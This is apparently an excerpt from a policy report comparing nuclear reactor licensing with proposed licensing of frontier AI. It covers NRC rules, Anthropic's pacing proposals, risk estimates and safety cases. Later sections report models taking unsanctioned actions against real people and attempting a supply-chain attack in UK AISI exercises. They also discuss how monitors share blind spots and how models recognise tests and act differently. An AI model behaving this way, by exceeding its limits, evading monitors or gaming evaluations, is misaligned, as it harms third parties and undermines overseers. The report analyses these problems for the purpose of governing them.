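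The largest package, which the NRC (2026) proposed on 1 July, is unfinished. It would cover almost every stage of a plant's life. For example, a company could begin certain early work on its site once the NRC had accepted its application for review. The order gave the agency 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish its new rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 26 February 2027 as the expected date for the final version of this package. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, had conceded to Power Magazine that some rules would be late, partly because of the number of public comments.

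The NRC can also review a reactor faster when it already knows the design. In December 2023, Kairos Power, a reactor start-up, received a permit to build its Hermes test reactor in Tennessee after about 26 months. The permit for its follow-up, Hermes 2, took about 16 months. Successive AI models from one developer probably share much of their security, monitoring and testing, so reviewers could reuse much of their earlier work. But the expert committee's new focus on novel technology would save little time for AI, because almost every frontier model has abilities that nobody has reviewed.

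### Where an AI developer might need permission

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, made an early and influential case for licences. It called for a process to set safety standards, registration and reporting to show regulators what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards. It suggested that developers assess risks before deployment, let outsiders scrutinise their models, and watch for new dangers afterwards. It presented licences as one possible means of enforcement, suited to the riskiest activities, and considered them for both deployment and development.

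*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) divides the process into more stages. In one version, a company such as Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and a developer such as OpenAI would need one licence to train a frontier model there and another to offer it to customers. Smith also considers a single licence for the whole process, and a licence for deployment alone that would depend on how safely the developer had trained the model. This last option would give little protection against theft during training and would not cover a company that never applied to deploy its model.

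Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed two approvals for the largest projects, one before large-scale training and the other before deployment. This is approval regulation, in which a company must run tests that satisfy a regulator before it can proceed, as drug makers do. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell warned that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI. The product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of the harms, and several companies may share the work of building and running one system.

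Reactor licensing has more stages than these proposals, and most of them have an AI counterpart.

| Reactor stage | Possible AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | Approval of a large training run | A finished reactor is harmless until somebody loads fuel, but a finished model can already be stolen or misused |
| Operating licence and fuel loading | Approval of internal use | Staff may test and use early versions of a model while training continues |
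| Stepwise increase in power | Use by a small team in a sandbox, then by more staff with more tools | Operators can reduce a reactor's power, but nobody can recall copied weights |
| Change control | Rules on further training, new tools and greater autonomy | An internal model may change every week |
| None | Approval of public release | Electricity does not carry the reactor's dangers to the customer, but a released model takes its abilities with it |

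A permit for a training run would have to cover more than a construction permit does, because training itself creates the hazard. Reviewers could not yet examine the model, but they could check the data centre's security, the schedule of tests during training, the developer's forecast of the model's abilities and the conditions under which the developer would stop training. Most of this would stay the same from one run to the next, so a regulator could approve a developer's facility and methods once, then let the developer start further runs within agreed limits by giving notice. The NRC does something similar when it certifies a standard reactor design.

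Smith's three licences don't cover internal use, because the last of them concerns customers. A licence for internal use could require pauses like those in a reactor's rise to full power. The developer would predict a new model's scores on tests of skills such as hacking, and give the model to a few staff in a sandbox. If the model did much better than predicted, the developer would have to explain why before giving more people access or letting the model run unsupervised.

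A version of 10 CFR 50.59 would help with internal systems that change daily, like the one in Kwon and Casper's example. The developer could make routine adjustments without approval and record them. It would need approval to replace the tests that earlier safety claims relied on, or to connect the model to the internet for the first time, since that allows new types of accident. Because small changes add up, the developer should compare each new version with the last one that somebody outside the company reviewed, not just with the previous day's.

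The nuclear rule depends on a long list of accidents that engineers have already analysed. AI developers have no agreed list, which makes it much harder to tell whether an accident is of a new type. San Onofre shows that owners can misjudge a change even with such a list, and AI developers would have to make these judgements far more often.

### Anthropic's proposals of June and November 2026

Anthropic supported only transparency laws in 2025. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have imposed useless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this with its own safety policy. Amodei writes that 95% of compliance work can go to requirements that turn out to matter little. Anthropic could rewrite its policy, but Congress takes much longer to rewrite a law.

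By June, Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules, and Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay. Under the proposal, an outside organisation or a government agency would test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse deployment if the risk was unacceptable. Developers would also have to protect their weights and report serious incidents promptly.

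Amodei took aviation as the model for AI rules, and wrote that AI might later come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter ones. Aviation regulators control test flights, but they protect passengers mainly by barring airlines from carrying them in uncertified designs. Similarly, under the June proposal, testers would check whether a model could automate AI research, but the government could block only its deployment. Automated research would probably start inside the company, before any customer had the model.

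The November plan would regulate much more of what happens inside the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. A developer would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. The government could block either activity, as well as public release, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

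Amodei also proposes what he calls a speed limit. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. The developer could still test the model or use it for other work during that time. Amodei wants to prevent a chain in which each model builds the next without human understanding.

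This is close to process regulation, because the wait applies to one activity inside the company. But it would be hard to enforce, because a coding assistant might fix a billing system and speed up a training program on the same day. An inspector would need detailed records of what the model had worked on, and a developer would have to separate research on abilities from research on safety, even though the two often overlap.

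On 30 November, Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company had also postponed the start of its next large training run from November to January, and would postpone it again if security had not improved enough. The delay had already freed staff to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is some evidence for pausing before training, since the company would otherwise have had a more capable model inside systems with these weaknesses. But Anthropic chose the length of both delays itself, and 14 days is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei recommends for everyone.

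### What a wait costs when models improve this fast

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, based mainly on software tasks. At that rate, the best models' task length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) during a review of *t* months.

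| Length of wait | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | 0.1 | 1.1-fold |
| 60 days (Amodei's lower figure) | 0.5 | 1.5-fold |
| 90 days (Amodei's upper figure) | 0.8 | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months (simplest contested NRC hearings) | 1.7 | 3.2-fold |
| 1 year (most contested NRC hearings) | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| 18 months (limit for a new reactor) | 5 | 32-fold |

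The best public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours in METR's tests. If the trend held, frontier models could do tasks of up to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work, by the end of an 18-month review. A developer that had submitted one of today's best models would then get an approval with nearly no commercial value, and the reviewers would have spent their time on a model that few people still cared about. After a 90-day review, the model would still be close to the frontier.

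These figures overstate the problem in one respect, because they are based on progress elsewhere continuing at the same speed. If the rule held back every leading developer, progress at the frontier would slow, though foreign developers outside the rule would still gain on those it covered. A regulator can also do much of its work before the model exists, and the NRC's new hearing rule similarly relies on working in parallel.

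Short waits seem to delay the most dangerous developments only modestly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled a wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027 and covering every incremental improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. It postponed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, postponed the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic's six-week delay to training produced a delay of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The uncertainty around all these medians is wide.

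Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, welcomes the wait as a first step but wants a longer one. He would prefer to cap the computation that companies can spend on AI research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much more critical of the 14-day version. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude, in which case the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

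The proposed wait is therefore a weak way to slow AI down, but it looks better as a period for inspection. Three months is long enough for outside testers to study a model before it can influence its successor, provided that somebody has the authority to extend the wait if the testers find a problem.

### Control by export order in June 2026

Although Congress had passed no licensing law, the Trump administration began to decide which models companies could release. Its executive order of 2 June stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version. Anthropic withdrew both models,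 and they returned on 1 July.

OpenAI had then planned a public release of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it launched the model on 26 June to a small group of partners. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the steps together amounted to a licensing regime, although no single one did. The think tank's Adam Conner made the same case in the online magazine Lawfare. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published its "voluntary" framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it.

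The power to stop a dangerous model at short notice can be valuable. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to the lack of limits. A reactor company can read the rules before it applies, answer the staff's questions, and challenge the NRC's decision in court. The AI companies faced what Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

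Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), the libertarian analyst Adam Thierer suggested that the administration's first priority was now to take down Anthropic, and worried about the treatment of politically unfavoured companies. The Center for American Progress, which is well to the left of R Street, shares this concern. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, subject to compulsory disclosure and court review.

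The administration had acquired something like the power to license a model's release, which has no counterpart in reactor law. None of the interventions that became public set conditions for training a model or for using it to build the next one, although both stages have counterparts in reactor law.

### How far licensing made nuclear power expensive

Nuclear power is the standard example of what can go wrong with licensing. Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, estimated in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that tightening regulation had quadrupled the cost of a US plant, after allowing for inflation. His main complaint was that the rules kept changing during construction, so builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* adds that only two reactors became operational in nearly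 40 years under the old process.

That count covers only reactors with a combined licence. Other reactors opened in the same period under older permits, including two at Watts Bar in Tennessee, in 1996 and 2016. Utilities also had reasons other than regulation to stop ordering plants, such as slow growth in demand and, later, cheap gas.

Studies of costs attribute less of the increase to regulation than Cohen did. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused over half of the rise in US costs between 1976 and 1987. Regulation may have caused some of the extra supervision by requiring checks and paperwork. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Lovering,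 Yip and Nordhaus (2016) compared several countries and found much smaller increases outside the United States. Costs fell in South Korea, which also requires licences for reactors.

At Vogtle the NRC's review took about four of the fifteen years between the application and the opening of the first new reactor. The project's cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion, mostly after the NRC had issued the licence. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt during construction. Unfinished plans and poor construction caused much of the delay and extra cost.

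This evidence counts most against rules that change mid-project. Before imposing most new requirements on an existing plant, the NRC now has to show that they would make it substantially safer and that the gain justifies the cost. AI law would need similar restraint, because tests and safeguards improve every few months. A developer could finish a training run under the rules in force when the run began, unless the regulator found a serious danger.

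### Who gains from a licence

The cost of an application matters most to newcomers. NuScale, a start-up that designs small reactors, said it spent over $500 million preparing to have its design certified, before it had built anything. An AI licence that cost $50 million a year would take 0.5% of a developer's budget if that budget were $10 billion, but half of it if it were $100 million. Smith warned in 2024 that excessive rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies.

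A high threshold answers part of this objection, because any company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford a well-designed application. The objection is stronger when applied to delay, since a newcomer with one model and no revenue may run out of money during a review that an established company could wait out. It also becomes stronger if the government lowers the threshold to keep up with more efficient training, because the law would then apply to much smaller firms.

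David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies bend regulation to serve themselves. Amodei had already written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of this. Anthropic does have an interest in rules that its rivals would find harder to follow, and in outside approval that reassures customers.

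But the parts of the plan would affect competition differently. Testing and security requirements bring fixed costs, which favour large developers, while the waiting period mostly slows whoever is in the lead. Anthropic's own version applies only to a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", so a rival that was catching up could use its new model for research immediately. A company that wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose that rule. Much of the effect on competition would depend on how a law defined "significantly greater capabilities", and on whether the leading companies helped to write the definition.

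Capture can also happen after a law passes. The US Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress split the two jobs in 1974 because critics had long argued that the commission put promotion first. An AI licensing agency would face a different pressure, since most of the people who understand frontier training work for the companies that would apply to it. The agency would have to pay well enough to hire some of them, and it would have to limit how soon they could go back to those companies.

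## Showing that the risk is low enough

Nuclear regulators have worked for seventy years on what licence applicants must prove, and they now combine fixed engineering tests with estimates of how often accidents will happen. AI developers can't yet produce reliable estimates of that kind. But regulators licensed the first power reactors without them, so the lack of such estimates does not by itself rule out licensing.

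### What a reactor's owner has to prove

The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and Congress left the regulator to decide what that means. In practice the NRC presumes that a plant gives adequate protection if it complies with the agency's rules. The applicant carries the burden of proof, so opponents don't have to prove that the plant is dangerous. In a 1973 case about the Vermont Yankee plant, an appeal board ruled that an applicant must show compliance to get an operating licence.

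The NRC has been more lenient with plants that already have a licence. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS’s Standard for Nuclear Power Safety*, nearly four dozen operating reactors had never met fire-protection rules that the agency adopted in 1981.

Much of the proof concerns design-basis accidents, a set of severe but credible accidents that the plant must survive. In one, a large pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water. Engineers assume that the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time, and must show that emergency cooling would still keep the metal cladding around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). The plant either passes or fails. As Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, this analysis does not estimate how likely the accident is. The pessimistic assumptions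 leave a margin for things the engineers don't know.

Defence in depth means using several different layers of protection, so that one failure does not expose the public. The NRC describes three physical barriers in a typical plant: the sealed cladding, the steel coolant system around it, and the containment building around both. Emergency plans and sites away from cities give some protection if all three fail.

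### The American safety goals

Passing these tests does not show how much risk remains. Engineers had no method for estimating it until 1975, when the government's Reactor Safety Study calculated the likelihood and consequences of many possible accidents. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain how safe a plant had to be. The agency tested draft safety goals from 1983 and adopted final ones in 1986.

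The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes two numerical goals. For people who live within a mile of a plant, the average risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. An American's yearly risk of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000, so a plant could add about 5 in 10 million. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Many in the industry had asked for 1%.

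Estimating deaths requires assumptions about the weather and how fast people evacuate, so the NRC's staff mostly use two simpler benchmarks. Serious damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation (10^-4 per reactor-year). A large release of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate should happen less than once in 100,000 years of operation (10^-5). A reactor that just meets the first benchmark also meets the second if its containment building fails early in no more than one in ten core-damage accidents. With about 95 reactors in the United States, the core-damage benchmark would allow roughly one damaged core a century.

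In 1990 the NRC's commissioners told staff to use these numbers to judge whether the rules as a whole were strict enough. They did not make meeting them a condition of getting a licence, because they decided the estimates were still too uncertain. The goals also leave out some important harms. No goal covers contaminated land, although that was a major result of the Chernobyl accident. The 1983 version excluded sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material because the NRC had no basis for measuring those risks. A numerical goal for frontier AI with the same exclusions would miss much of what it needed to cover, because stolen weights and models that work against their developers are among the main dangers.

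### Britain's "reasonably practicable" test

British law requires operators to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator can stop adding safeguards only when the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. A regulator might therefore insist on a £2 million filter that prevents £1 million of harm, even though the filter would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. In a prosecution, the operator has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

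Britain's nuclear regulator uses two numerical limits alongside this duty. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. An operator whose risk falls between the limits must keep looking for improvements. In the United States, by contrast, once a plant complies, the NRC has to justify most new requirements.

ALARP could suit AI because British regulators often decide what is practicable by looking at good practice elsewhere. If one AI developer required two people to approve any access to its weights, a competitor would have to explain why it could not do the same. Neither company would have to calculate the probability of theft. But comparing developers works badly if the whole industry's practice is inadequate, as Acharya and Delaney believe it is for weight security.

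### A worked risk assessment

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often accidents will happen. They list events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and trace what happens if each safeguard works or fails. They then calculate how often accidents will happen from the chances of these events and of safeguard failures. They estimate a safeguard's reliability mainly from test and operating records for its parts. A full study of a reactor can cover thousands of sequences of events.

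Suppose that a plant loses outside power 0.1 times a year, or once a decade, and has two backup systems that each fail once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, the accident frequency is:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10^-5 a year

That is ten times better than the core-damage benchmark. Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood or the same maintenance mistake. The chance of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per demand. Each system also has a 0.009 chance of failing by itself, and the chance that both do so is 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The accident frequency becomes:

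0.1 × (0.001 + 0.000081) ≈ 1.1 × 10^-4 a year

The plant no longer meets the benchmark, although each backup system is as reliable as before. The table adds a third system that also fails once in 100 demands.

| Backup systems | Accidents per year |
|---|---|
| Two, with independent failures | 1.0 × 10^-5 |
| Two, with a tenth of failures shared | 1.1 × 10^-4 |
| Three of the same kind, with a tenth of failures shared by all | 1.0 × 10^-4 |
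| Two of the same kind, with a tenth shared, plus an unrelated third | 1.1 × 10^-6 |

Adding a third copy of the same system hardly reduces the risk, because the cause that disables the first two disables the third as well, whereas adding a system that has nothing in common with them reduces the risk a hundredfold.

### How the estimates compared with real accidents

In some of the worst nuclear accidents and near misses, a single cause disabled several safeguards. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cables that served several safety systems. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. One generator of a different type, cooled by air and in a separate building, kept running and helped save two reactors.

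The world's power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 years. In that time, the best-known accidents have melted or destroyed five reactor cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, or 2.5 times the American benchmark of 10^-4 per reactor-year. Counting Fukushima as a single accident gives about one in 6,700. These figures suggest that the industry as a whole has not done better than the benchmark, but the accidents are too few, and the reactor designs too different, to show that any particular plant's estimate was wrong.

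Critics have found problems in risk estimates for individual plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. In the original calculations, an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah. In later calculations, it was only twice as likely, so most of the original gap probably came from how the risk was calculated. The group also found that a backup shutdown system in General Electric's reactors had been far less reliable in use than estimated.

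Risk assessment has a better record of finding weak points. The Three Mile Island accident involved a string of equipment failures and human errors. Touzet and colleagues write that analysts had difficulty predicting such a sequence by studying design-basis accidents, but that they could model it with the newer methods. By 1985 the NRC's expert committee had concluded that the assessments were very valuable for setting priorities, but that the agency should normally use them together with traditional reviews.

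### Capability tests and safety cases for AI

AI developers' main evidence comes from capability tests. The material on Mythos 5.2 that Mowshowitz reviews includes biology and hacking tests, a METR report on the model's abilities, and an assessment of the danger from its own behaviour. Anthropic wrote that assessment as an update to an earlier one, so any mistakes in the earlier one may carry over.

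A capability test measures a possible source of harm but not how likely the harm is. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, point out that a developer who measures only capabilities can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they reduce it enough. Limits on risk are also often vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that terms such as "meaningful uplift" (significant help to somebody making a weapon) are too imprecise to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because the company had not stated how much risk it would accept.

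A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain that reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, so the burden of proof is the same as for a reactor. The paper sketches a case for a model that anyone can use online. It defines unacceptable risk as a chance of at least 1 in 10 million a year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people, and argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause one. The argument includes a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and for some further training. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer has to write a new case.

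The limit in this sketch is only an example, but it shows how much would have to be inferred from limited evidence. By a standard statistical rule, being 95% confident from experience alone that the risk is below the limit would take about 3 ÷ 10^-7, or 30 million, years of operation without such an event. Reactor engineers can't wait 30,000 years to confirm a core-damage estimate of 10^-4 either, but they can test a pump 300 times and combine the results for many parts. An AI developer would have to estimate the probability of mass death from the results of capability tests, and the sketch relies on experts' choice of "red lines" for that step.

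It is also becoming impossible to argue that models are too weak to cause some kinds of harm. Models have already broken into real companies' systems, so developers arguing that the risk from hacking is low now have to show that their safeguards work or that the model won't misuse its abilities. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to show this reliably for much more dangerous systems.

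Safety cases have failed in older industries as well. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that the aircraft was safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer cited by Touzet and colleagues, argues that safety cases would be more useful if the people writing them tried to show that the system was unsafe. A regulator could pay a separate team to do that.

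### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

Murray and colleagues produced one of the most detailed attempts to estimate AI risk in numbers. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by states, and estimated the yearly damage from each by multiplying four things:

number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

For each kind of attack, they first estimated the damage with little or no use of AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task in two standard hacking tests. The factors multiply, so if AI raised all four by 50%, the damage would rise about fivefold (1.5^4).

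To get the answers, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, nine of whom gave estimates for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The nine discussed their differences and then estimated again. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), notes that the nuclear industry also uses expert judgement this way. Because consulting experts takes weeks or months, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts and used its estimates for the full set of attacks. A computer simulation then drew thousands of values from the estimates to produce a range for the total damage.

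In the models, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine cases. The damage fell in the other two, which the researchers attribute partly to simulated experts who gave ranges that were too narrow. For ransomware, where the researchers could compare simulated experts with human ones, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in damage were much larger, sometimes by more than a factor of ten.

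Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and a disagreement that large justifies their warning. Their work is still useful because it shows where experts disagree, but it covers only people who misuse a model. A licence for training or internal use would need similar risk models for theft and for agents that escape, and there is even less evidence on those.

Others have proposed coarser methods. Touzet and colleagues describe a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) that sorts harms into six levels of severity and places their likelihood in broad bands, because precise probabilities would be misleading for events that have never happened. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, discuss how governments could write limits into regulation. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers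 model the risks, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare them with limits set in advance. The nuclear system is similar, but the NRC had decades of experience with operating reactors before it relied much on such risk estimates.

### The missing failure rates

The worked example used a failure rate of one in 100 demands. AI developers have some counts of failures, but these are hard to turn into a rate. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise with internet access and without the model's usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%. With so few runs, the true rate in that exercise could plausibly be between 11% and 35%.

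Anthropic's records give very different figures. Its first search found three break-ins among about 141,000 test transcripts in which the model might have had internet access, or one in 47,000. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four, or one in 120 million. None of these figures is a general failure rate for a Claude model. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything, while AISI's exercise gave it an unusually good one.

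Nuclear engineers avoid this problem by counting how often a part is needed and how often it fails. If a pump has to start 1,000 times and fails ten times, its failure rate is 1%. AI developers could similarly count how often a model could have crossed a boundary and how often it did, under conditions close to everyday use. They could start collecting such records now, but the figures would go out of date with each new model, whereas a pump's record remains useful for decades. Anthropic's sandbox tests show how quickly the rate can change between models.

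### Safeguards that depend on similar models

Developers commonly use one frontier model to monitor another, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Two models from the same company may share training data, methods and blind spots. If half of their failures had a shared cause, instead of a tenth, the accident frequency in the worked example would be about 5 × 10^-4 a year, 50 times the estimate for independent safeguards. Reactor engineers can estimate the fraction of failures with a shared cause from operating records, but nobody knows that fraction for AI monitors.

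Using another company's model as the monitor may not solve the problem. In July 2026, during AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people will install, against real people who had no part in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated repeat of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Models from other companies made similar mistakes. A monitor with the same weakness might accept that reasoning and let the attack continue.

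Monitors are also losing some of what they rely on, such as an agent's written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make an agent easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A deliberate attack would be worse still. The reactor calculation assumes that floods and pump failures are not deliberately timed, whereas an agent trying to avoid detection would look for actions that every monitor misses.

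The table of backup systems suggests adding a safeguard of a different kind as a partial remedy. A computer with no network connection does not share a monitoring model's blind spots. Neither does a human who must approve each transfer of data, although people who approve hundreds of requests a day become careless.

### Models that recognise tests

A pump works the same way in a test as in an emergency, but a product that can detect tests may behave differently during them. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming them to. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor.

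A model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, it judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimated how those choices changed. Without that estimate, a regulator can't know whether the test results look too good, or by how much.

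Reading what a model writes is not enough to detect whether it knows it is being tested. In the same AISI tests, Opus 4.6 disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor. Apollo Research (2026) therefore wants outside testers to have access to models' internals. They could then suppress the internal signals linked to recognising a test and see whether the model behaves worse. This check should become a condition of any licence that relies on behavioural tests, although its reliability depends on how well researchers can identify the right signals.

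AISI's July exercise shows the opposite mistake, in which a model treats real people as part of a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seemed to think the situation was simulated. A licensing agency therefore has a strong reason to refuse permission after a bad test result, but only a weak reason to grant it after a good one.

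### Licensing without the numbers

The early history of nuclear power suggests a way to deal with all these obstacles. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that safety depended on recognising possible accidents, making them unlikely by design, and using containment and isolation to protect the public if one happened. Its engineers could not calculate the probabilities of accidents, according to the NRC, so they assumed accidents worse than they expected and worked out an upper limit on the harm.

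At first, reactor safety depended largely on distance. A rule of thumb from 1950 set the radius of the empty zone around a reactor, in miles, at 0.01 × √*P*, where *P* is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A research reactor of 20 megawatts needed about 1.4 miles. A modern power reactor of 3,000 megawatts would need about 17, which would rule out most useful sites. Companies wanted to build closer to cities, and regulators let them use strong containment buildings in place of much of the distance.

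An AI regulator could begin in a similar way, with a short list of design-basis accidents, such as an employee trying to copy the weights or an agent finding an unknown flaw in its sandbox. The developer would have to show that its containment held in each case with any one safeguard switched off. Inspectors could check this by switching safeguards off, without estimating any probabilities. The test environments behind Anthropic's four incidents would have failed this test, because a single setup error connected the models to the internet and no other barrier stopped them.

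This approach is harder to apply to AI. The early engineers knew roughly how much radioactive material a reactor held, and no accident could release more than that. Nobody can calculate a similar upper limit for the harm from stolen weights, and distance doesn't protect against a thief who works over a network. Touzet and colleagues add that developers don't understand their models' inner workings well enough to guarantee how the models will behave. Conservative margins are therefore more convincing for the computers around a model than for the model itself.

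They also suit isolated tests better than everyday internal use, where the model must work with the company's other systems. Permission for internal use would depend on monitors whose reliability nobody can yet measure, so the outcome would often depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer bore it, the model would stay in the sandbox until the evidence improved.

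## Review of single experiments

Gain-of-function review is meant to determine, preferably before an experiment starts, whether it is worth its risk. Containment rules and licences, which govern how a laboratory or plant works, seldom settle that question. The United States has rewritten its review system several times since 2012. The latest version, from July 2026, is based on what an experiment might produce rather than which organism it uses, so it is the easiest to imagine applying to AI.

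### The bird flu papers of 2011

By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people. That September Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, announced that his team had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do. The team had engineered a few mutations into the virus, then passed it from ferret to ferret ten times, until it could infect animals in neighbouring cages. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had obtained a similar result with a hybrid of H5N1 and a human flu virus.

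*How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, in The New Atlantis, describes a split among scientists. Some regarded such experiments as invaluable preparation for future pandemics, while others feared that an accident with these viruses could start one.

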